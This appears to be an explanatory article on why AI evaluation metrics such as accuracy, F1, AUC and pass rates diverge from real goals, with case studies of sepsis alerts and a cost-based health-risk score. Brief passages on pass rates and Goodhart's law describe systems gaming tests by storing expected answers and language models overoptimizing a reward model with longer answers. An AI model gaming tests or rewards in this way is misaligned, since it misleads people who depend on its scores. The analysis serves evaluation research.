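# Task-specific evaluation metrics for AI systems and why they fail to capture success

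## Metrics, proxies and goals

Task-specific evaluation metrics are rules for scoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system on one job. A hospital counts how many cases of an illness a warning system catches. A software company counts how many programming tasks a coding assistant completes, and a retailer tracks how fast its chat service answers and how customers rate it. People use these numbers to decide which system to buy, which version to release and, in research, which method counts as an advance. The numbers are easy to produce and reproduce, and they allow people to compare systems. But they often measure something other than what the buyer wants, and the difference can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two systems.

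A junk-mail filter illustrates how goals, proxies and metrics differ. The owner of an inbox wants to read every message that matters and waste no time on the rest. That is the goal, the real-world result the system is meant to bring about. Nobody can observe it directly across millions of inboxes, so the developer chooses a proxy, something countable that should rise and fall with the goal. Here the proxy is agreement with users who press a "report junk" button. The metric is the exact rule for turning that agreement into a number. The developer compares the filter's verdict on each of 10,000 stored messages with its label (the answer recorded as correct, here the button press), then divides the number of agreements by 10,000 to get a score, say 98.7%. The 10,000 messages and the scoring rule together form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. Strictly speaking, a proxy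 is itself a metric, used in place of a goal that nobody measures directly.

Each step can make the metric a worse measure of the goal. Some users press the button on newsletters they once signed up for. The stored messages may be two years old. The division gives a lost job offer the same weight as a stray advertisement. An outcome measure avoids most of these problems by measuring the goal, or something very close to it, in real use. For example, the developer could ask a sample of owners to go through their junk folders and count the messages they would have wanted. This is slower and more expensive, which is the main reason developers use proxies.

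### Four counts and the formulas built on them

Many AI systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a card transaction is fraudulent. Comparing the answers with the labels gives four counts, which make up the confusion matrix. A true positive (TP) is a fraud that the system flags, and a false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a legitimate transaction that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a fraud that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a legitimate transaction that it lets through.

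In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transactions, 20 are fraudulent, so the base rate (the share of cases in which the condition is present) is 2%. System A finds 10 of the frauds and raises no false alarms. System B finds all 20 and raises 20 false alarms. The table also includes a system that never raises an alarm. Each missed fraud costs $500, and each false alarm costs $10.

| | Formula | System A | System B | No alarms at all |
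|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | TP | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| False positives | FP | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| False negatives | FN | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| True negatives | TN | 980 | 960 | 980 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 1.00 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Cost | $500 × FN + $10 × FP | $5,000 | $200 | $10,000 |

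Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. Precision is the share of the cases it flags that are true cases, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of true cases that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays low when either is low. For example, a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.51 but an F1 of 0.04. F1 ignores true negatives, which makes sense for a search engine, where correctly leaving out millions of irrelevant documents should not inflate the score.

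System A has higher accuracy than system B, and their F1 scores are equal, but B is better by a factor of 25 when measured in money. B's accuracy is 98%, the same as that of a system that never raises an alarm, because only 2% of cases call for one.

Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) explain in *Selecting a classification performance measure* why such reversals are unavoidable. The test set fixes the number of true cases and non-cases, so only two of the four counts can vary freely, for instance misses and false alarms. Different metrics combine those two counts into a single number in different ways. When they ranked four standard classification methods on two public data sets by ten measures, the order changed radically from measure to measure.

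Fraud detection shows how much the base rate matters. If 1 transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent and a system correctly classifies 99% of both fraudulent and legitimate transactions, then out of 100,000 transactions it flags 99 of the 100 frauds. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 legitimate transactions, which is 999. Although the system is 99% accurate, 999 of its 1,098 alarms, or 91%, are false.

### Every metric sets a price on errors

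The $500 and the $10 are explicit prices. Accuracy, precision and F1 include no prices, but anyone who ranks systems by one of them still trades misses against false alarms at some rate. For accuracy, the rate is one to one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states this as an identity: accuracy equals one minus twice the expected loss when the two kinds of error are weighted equally. The paper notes that maximising accuracy in criminal sentencing would treat a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

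The exchange rate between misses and false alarms is harder to see in F1. If F1 is held constant, one miss is equivalent to (2 − F1) / F1 false alarms. At an F1 of 0.67 the rate is two false alarms per miss, so A and B tie because B has 10 fewer misses but 20 more false alarms. At an F1 of 0.2 the rate is nine to one, and it falls towards one to one as F1 approaches 1. The weight F1 gives to a missed fraud therefore depends on how well the system performs, not on what the fraud costs the bank. In the example, the bank treats one miss as equivalent to 50 false alarms.

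Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, found the same dependence in the decision rule. If a system's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the cases it puts at 30% turn out to be true, then the alarm threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the system can reach. Whether a transaction triggers an alarm can therefore depend on which other transactions are in the batch. It also follows that if a system has no information and gives every case the same probability, flagging everything maximises expected F1.

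*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) traces the problem to the denominator in the formula for one minus F1. One minus F1 equals the number of errors divided by the sum of true cases and alarms. For A that is 10 / (20 + 10) and for B it is 20 / (20 + 40), both one third. B makes twice as many errors but raises four times as many alarms, which doubles the denominator. Between two systems with equal error costs, F1 is higher for the one that raises more alarms, whether or not they are correct, and Ferrer considers this an odd thing to reward.

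Her alternative is expected cost, which is the sum of each count multiplied by its price, divided by the number of cases. A costs $5.00 per transaction and B costs $0.20. For reference, she divides this figure by the cost per transaction of the best system that ignores its input. In the example, that system flags everything and costs $9,800 in total, slightly less than flagging nothing. A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.02, and a score above 1 would mean that the bank was better off without the system. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) likewise recommends expected cost for all classification decisions and advises against F1 and its weighted variants.

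The obvious objection is that somebody has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Ferrer would have developers settle this with experts in the task, but the experts may disagree, or the answer may vary from one user to the next. The objection seems to me weaker than it first looks.

B costs less than A whenever a miss costs more than two false alarms, so a bank that knows only that a miss costs between ten and a hundred times as much as a false alarm can still choose B. When the choice depends on where in the range the true ratio lies, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over a plausible range of ratios. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, averages the loss over every possible ratio.

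Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, with a share above 50%, while papers at the third, a health conference, leaned towards AUC. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because a language model did the counting. But the prevalence of accuracy is consistent with an older meta-analysis cited by Hand and colleagues, in which some 97% of reported performance results were error rates (one minus accuracy).

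### AUC: judging the ranking

Most systems produce a score for each case first and compare it with a threshold afterwards. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. Plotting recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUC is the area under it:

AUC = ∫ recall d(false positive rate) = P(score of a random true case > score of a random non-case)

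The second expression, which leaves out ties, is easier to work with. Pairing each of 20 frauds with each of 980 legitimate transactions gives 19,600 pairs, and AUC is the share of pairs in which the fraud has the higher score. A system that orders 18,620 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.95. Correcting a misordered pair adds 1/19,600, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that the gain is the same wherever the mistake is in the ranking.

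AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which helps when nobody knows yet how a system will operate. But it still weighs false alarms against missed cases. Flores and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Hand, show that for calibrated scores AUC amounts to an average loss over many ratios between the weights of these two errors, and the system's own scores determine how much each ratio counts. In cancer screening, the model's scores therefore determine how heavily a missed cancer counts. A bank eventually has to pick a threshold, and the system with the higher AUC may perform worse at that threshold.

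*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that when a condition is rare, the false positive rate can be low despite many false alarms, because it divides them by all non-cases. System B has a false positive rate of 2%, yet half of its alarms are false. The usual advice is to plot precision against recall instead and take the area under that curve. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC* disputes this advice because the area under the precision-recall curve rewards corrections near the top of the ranking most. An evaluator who is worried about misses should care most about true cases with low scores, however rare the condition is.

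### Passing the test and meeting the goal

For a system that writes programs or carries out tasks, the metric is often a pass rate. Two kinds of error separate it from the true success rate. A false pass is an output that satisfies the metric and fails the goal, and a false fail is an output that satisfies the goal and fails the metric. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives the relation between them:

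pass rate − true success rate = rate of false passes − rate of false fails

The gap between the pass rate and the true success rate equals false passes minus false fails, as a share of all programs, because real successes that pass count toward both rates. For example, if 60 of 100 programs pass their tests, but 15 of those do not do what the user wanted (false passes) and 5 of the 40 rejected programs do (false fails), the true success rate is 50% and the pass rate overstates it by 15 − 5 = 10 points. With 10 errors of each kind, the two rates would be equal even though the test misjudged 20 of the 100 programs, so equal rates do not prove that the test is good.

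Sunehag calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A sound test can only understate success, and a complete one can only overstate it. Checking a program on a finite list of inputs is complete if the expected answers are right, because a correct program will pass. It is not sound, because a program that only stores those answers also passes but is useless on any other input. If storing the answers takes less work than solving the problem, a search for the easiest way to pass will end with a program that stores them.

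### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described a similar effect in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect, which call for different remedies.

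Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy consists of the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for favourable noise. This happens even if nobody cheats or changes their behaviour. If proxy and goal correlate at 0.6 and the relation is linear, a system 3 standard deviations above average on the proxy is expected to be 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 standard deviations above average on the goal. Under a normal distribution, the true value varies around 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a rival only 2 standard deviations above average on the proxy still has about a 30% chance of being the better system.

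Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. It describes the effect as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a statistician can discount the score. Both are right in a sense, since discounting corrects the estimate from 3 to 1.8 but does not reveal which of the top systems were lucky. The linear model is also a favorable case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the noise follows a normal distribution. When extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than extreme values of the goal, proxy and goal can correlate negatively among the highest scores. Choosing the top scorer is then worse than choosing a system with a somewhat lower score.

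Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for extreme values of a metric leads to conditions where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds faster than they were designed to measure. A formula that links measured wind to damage, fitted on ordinary days, fails in a hurricane. Data from ordinary days don't show this failure, so it is harder to anticipate than the regressional effect.

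Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a proxy, or on something related to it, in a way that does not advance the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking can raise their marks without teaching them the subject. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models, which developers often train to score well on a second model that predicts human ratings. Longer answers may earn better ratings because informative answers tend to be long, but training for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

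Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. In the standard story, which is probably apocryphal, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and residents bred cobras to collect the money. A closer parallel to AI evaluation is a vendor that trains its system on a buyer's published test questions. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not seem like what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, since Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse under pressure, while regression to the mean is present from the start. The wide usage is still convenient for evaluation because both effects make the winner of a comparison look better than it is.

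### Construct validity and three faults

Goodhart's law describes how a proxy can get worse once people optimize for it, but a proxy can also be poor from the start. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates qualities that can be observed directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, from constructs that can only be inferred, such as mathematical reasoning. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also handle the textbook. It is much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which includes common sense and adaptability that olympiad problems hardly test. On this view, validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same score may support a modest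 claim but not an ambitious one.

Three different faults can come between a score and the goal, and the fraud example can show each of them.

A metric's formula is wrong when it gives correct counts the wrong weights. Accuracy ranked A above B for this reason, even though every transaction had the correct ground-truth label. This fault is easy to fix, because anyone who has the four counts can apply better weights without running the system again.

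Wrong labels make the counts wrong. Suppose the bank records a fraud only when a customer complains, and 5 of B's 20 false alarms were frauds that nobody noticed. With correct labels, there are 25 frauds, of which A missed 15 and B missed none. B's false alarms fall to 15, and both systems have an accuracy of 98.5%. A no longer leads, although neither the formula nor the systems have changed. The bank could not have found this error by recalculating from the original table and would have had to investigate the transactions.

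The last fault is that a metric can measure part of the goal correctly and miss the rest. Even if the labels are correct and the costs assigned to errors are fair, system B may raise its alarms an hour after the money has left the account, or block so many honest customers' purchases that they change banks. The confusion matrix records neither the delay nor the lost customers, so detecting them requires a separate measurement of what happens after the alarm.

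## A sepsis alert judged by its accuracy

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. At least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year and about 350,000 die, according to a government estimate in HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* (2026). Antibiotics and intravenous fluids help most when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the first symptoms are vague and resemble those of milder illnesses, so doctors still miss cases.

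A sepsis alert is meant to get patients treated sooner than they would have been without it, so that more of them survive. An alert can be correct without helping to do this. If the doctor started antibiotics an hour before the alert, the alert only takes up the doctor's time.

### From hospital records to an alert

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software that covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to its chief executive (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that software. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

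The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item in the record, such as a temperature, a laboratory result or a prescription, by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data. The software recalculates the score, which runs from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of several validations of the model, explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

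His hospital set the alert threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The threshold is low because missing a case of sepsis is worse than raising a false alarm. If the scores were calibrated, alerting at 6% would amount to treating one missed case as about as bad as 16 false alarms (94 / 6).

Epic's internal documentation listed the model's AUC as 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. An AUC in that range means the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it about four times in five. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly.

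### The 2021 validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's academic medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if it met the government's surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 of them, about 7%, involved sepsis.

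The model's AUC was 0.63. Its score reached 6 in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), yet it missed 1,709 sepsis cases.

| | Epic model, alert at 6 or above | No alerts at all |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 843 | 0 |
| False positives | 6,128 | 0 |
| False negatives | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| True negatives | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Accuracy | 79.6% | 93.4% |
| Precision | 12.1% | undefined |
| Recall | 33.0% | 0 |
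| F1 | 0.18 | 0 |

A system that never raised an alert would have been almost 14 percentage points more accurate. This is strong evidence against accuracy as a metric, but little evidence about the model. Compared with never raising an alert, each alert turns a wrong answer into a right one if the patient has sepsis and a right answer into a wrong one if the patient does not. Any system with a precision below 50% is therefore less accurate than one that never raises an alert. But because sepsis is so dangerous, a doctor might still want an alert that is right one time in four.

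Expected cost is a fairer measure of the model than accuracy. By this measure, the model is better than never alerting whenever catching one case outweighs about 7.3 false alarms (6,128 / 843). Many hospitals would accept that trade if all 843 correct alerts helped a patient.

Most of these alerts could not have helped much. Only 183 of these patients had failed to receive timely antibiotics, which Healthcare Innovation defines as within three hours after the onset of sepsis. The other 660 got the drugs in time. If only the 183 count as useful, one in every 38 hospitalisations with an alert had a useful one, and the alerts are worthwhile only if catching one such patient justifies about 37 unnecessary interruptions. Even this count is generous, because a busy doctor may not act on a useful alert.

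### Alerts that arrive after the doctor's suspicion

The 660 patients illustrate a weakness in how researchers usually test prediction models. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The prescription is one of the model's inputs, and the score passes 6 at 12:30. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that compares the alert with the criteria will count this as a correct prediction with two and a half hours of warning, although the doctor suspected the infection before the alert.

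Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage and measure its effect. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan centre, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They gave each one the highest score it had reached by a certain point, then moved that point earlier. Their strictest test counted only scores up to the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

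| Scores included | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The precision of 5% is the base rate, which a hospital could match by alerting on patients at random. The middle row, the usual test, looks better largely because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had ordered treatment or tests before the criteria were met. The AUC was 0.61 when only scores before the fluid order counted, but 0.53 when only scores before the blood culture counted. Doctors may order a culture once they strongly suspect sepsis, so this pattern is consistent with the model picking up their suspicion.

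The 0.87 is an AUC, not a share of cases. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, misreads it as meaning that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. On those same scores, the model caught 79% of sepsis cases, and 84% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

Leakage does not account for the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Records also contain less information early in a stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, the earlier and thinner record could explain 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, leaving 0.06 for its dependence on clinicians' behaviour.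 The distinction hardly matters to a hospital, since the alert failed in the hours when it could have changed the treatment. It matters more to developers, because removing the prescriptions from the inputs would not by itself produce an early warning.

Timing also helps explain why Epic and the Michigan researchers reported such different AUCs. Epic's label for sepsis was based on treatment and care, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition based on billing codes and a different time of onset. If onset means the moment clinicians act, a model that detects the first steps of their response will appear to predict onset well.

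Results elsewhere were mixed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) compiles outside tests of the first version, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Michigan may therefore have been a difficult setting for the model. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a recall of 14.7% within a six-hour window and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

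### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the model was meant to find the harder cases, and that in real use it would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The company also objected that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning that should come before deployment and had picked a threshold that flagged a broad group of patients.

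The complaint about the threshold is weak. The first version had fixed weights, so a hospital could change the threshold but not retrain the model, and AUC already covers every threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than 67% of the cases. The hospital used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's range.

Epic's argument about the 183 patients was stronger. They are the right people to count, and recall, precision and AUC give them no more weight than the other 660. But finding them takes a lot of staff attention. The 2026 commentary reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as well as to the model.

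In November 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed several of the criticisms. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Each hospital can train the model on its own records. Epic also changed the label to Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function.

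Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version at the same recall. The researchers also repeated the test that the first version had failed, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and in the cases the model caught, the median warning before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites.

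This is a real improvement, and the old verdict on Epic's model should not be applied to the new one. The figures should still be adjusted down somewhat. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower recall there from 60% to about 42%.

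As the researchers applied it, the Sepsis-3 label also missed some cases, because a suspected infection required both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated was therefore recorded as a non-case, and an alert for that patient counted as a false alarm, even though such patients would benefit most from an alert.

The onset time in the label may also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Sepsis is easier to recognise in a written summary than on a ward at night, so this figure probably overstates the gap in practice. Still, an alert that is on time according to the label can come after clinicians would have started antibiotics.

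The alert burden depends heavily on whether one counts patients or alerts. Many validations count each patient once, using the highest score of the stay, but nurses and doctors have to deal with each alert as it appears. If each alert is counted, staff at the four systems would evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning in the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts without making the remaining ones more accurate.

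By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first. The study by Wong, Currey and colleagues did not examine whether patients at the four systems were less likely to die.

### TREWS and the evidence on deaths

Of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), only three reported the clinical results of using the alert. The other eight reported only diagnostic metrics. One of the three evaluated the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed and tested in five hospitals.

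At one hospital, after feedback from staff, TREWS alerted only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, which meant fewer false alarms but less warning time. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of TREWS's 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they judged. Recall was 82%. The 38% is not strictly comparable with the precision of Epic's model, because the clinicians who decided whether an alert was correct had just read it.

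*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that, for the mortality study, researchers monitored 590,736 patients and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Excluding patients who were already on antibiotics when the alert appeared removes much of the timing problem. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had lower mortality than those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer.

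But every patient in this comparison had an alert. The study compares fast with slow responses to TREWS and has no group of similar patients in hospitals without the system. A slow response may be a sign of something else that raises the risk of death, such as a staff shortage on the ward or an unusual form of sepsis that is hard to recognise and treat. In Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, Roy Adams, one of the researchers, said that the team had controlled for as many factors as possible and that conditions such as workload had little influence on how quickly staff responded. However, statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

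The result is good evidence that a prompt response to an alert is associated with survival, but much weaker evidence that installing TREWS saves lives, because some patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly would have been treated quickly without TREWS. Scientific American blurred this difference by calling the work a trial whose results suggest that TREWS reduced mortality.

### Randomised trials

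Comparing a hospital before and after it installs an alert provides a group without alerts, but deaths may already have been falling. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) followed 718,000 patients in the English health service and found 5% to 12% lower odds of death after hospitals introduced sepsis screening tools. After adjustment for existing trends, the reduction remained significant in two of the three hospital groups that introduced them. Randomising who gets the alert, or when, addresses this problem.

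Several trials of sepsis alerts have found faster or more complete care. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. In another trial, an automated system paged clinicians when a patient was about to miss a step in the recommended treatment. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports that 22.7% of patients in the paging group received the full set of treatments, against 17.1% of the controls, while mortality was 8.4% and 8.3% respectively. With 1,377 patients, the trial was too small to rule out a difference in mortality of nearly 3 percentage points in either direction, so it does not show whether the extra compliance saved lives.

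A trial with 598 emergency patients came closer to the goal. It combined a warning flag in the record with an automatic message to a pharmacist, and the median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. The message may have mattered as much as the prediction, because it reached someone who could get the drug to the patient.

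The largest result on deaths comes from a much simpler alert. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, randomised the order in which 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals switched on a screening alert, and followed 60,055 patients. The alert used the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a bedside checklist of breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and went off when two of the three were abnormal. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Doctors were also about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert.

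This trial's results also warrant caution. Every ward eventually got the alert, so the months with it came later on average than the months without it, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which the trial ran through, may have affected the two periods differently. The checklist was positive in 14.6% of patients in the screening group and 17.6% in the comparison group, where it ran silently, which could mean that the screened patients were somewhat healthier to begin with. The wards also received staff training along with the score, and NEJM Journal Watch notes that the hospitals expected nurses and physicians to acknowledge and document each alert.

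The Thai model, with an AUC of 0.93, significantly outperformed the checklist at recognising sepsis, and Wong, Currey and colleagues also rank Epic's second version above it. A hospital that chose its alert by AUC would therefore pass over the checklist, even though it has the strongest randomised evidence of preventing deaths.

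## A health-risk score trained to predict cost

Impact Pro, a risk score from the health services company Optum, did well at the task its developer had set. It predicted what each patient's care would cost in the following year, and Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs. But health systems used the score to find the patients who most needed extra care, and spending is a biased record of need. Of the three faults that can separate a score from its goal, this one is in the labels. Checking the bills would not have revealed it, because every amount on them may be correct.

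### Spending as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to help keep a condition such as diabetes from turning into an emergency. Nurses and appointments are scarce, so health systems have to choose whom to enrol. Ideally they would choose the patients who would benefit most, but that requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems simplify this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, so they only have to predict need. However, no insurance database records need directly.

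For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had rare access to such a system's inputs, outputs and training objective, as well as data on the patients' later health. The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next year. At the large academic hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the software prompted the patient's primary care doctor to consider enrolment.

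Cost seemed a reasonable target because sicker patients generally cost more, claims record costs accurately, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. It was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used risk models, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

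### Equal scores, unequal health

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same risk score, first by their later costs and then by how ill they were.

| At the same risk score | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Spending, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
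| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

An auditor who looked only at spending would have found almost nothing wrong. The gap appears when Black and White patients with the same score are compared on illness. It doesn't depend on how doctors record diagnoses, because laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among the Black patients. Their systolic blood pressure, for example, was 5.7 mmHg higher.

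A simulation estimated how the gap affected places in the programme. It swapped a white patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second number comes from a simulation that used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. It is therefore better as a measure of the disparity's size than as a forecast of what an improved algorithm would achieve.

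An ordinary fairness check could have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients the score selected, so anyone comparing the two percentages might have concluded that the score favoured them. It still selected too few, because they were much sicker on average, with 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20 for white patients.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

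A score is calibrated for cost if patients with the same score have the same average cost, whichever group they belong to. This places no condition on how ill they are. Suppose, as a simplified example, that spending is proportional to illness and that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient but only $1,600 for an equally ill Black patient. If the score is a correct prediction of cost in dollars, then:

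number of conditions = score / spending per condition

At a score of $8,000, a white patient has four conditions and a Black patient has five. Both go on to cost $8,000, so the score is perfectly calibrated for cost in both groups, even though the Black patient is sicker. When both patients have four conditions, the white patient scores $8,000 and the Black patient scores $6,400. If the programme admits everyone above $7,000, it takes the white patient and leaves out the Black patient, although they are equally ill.

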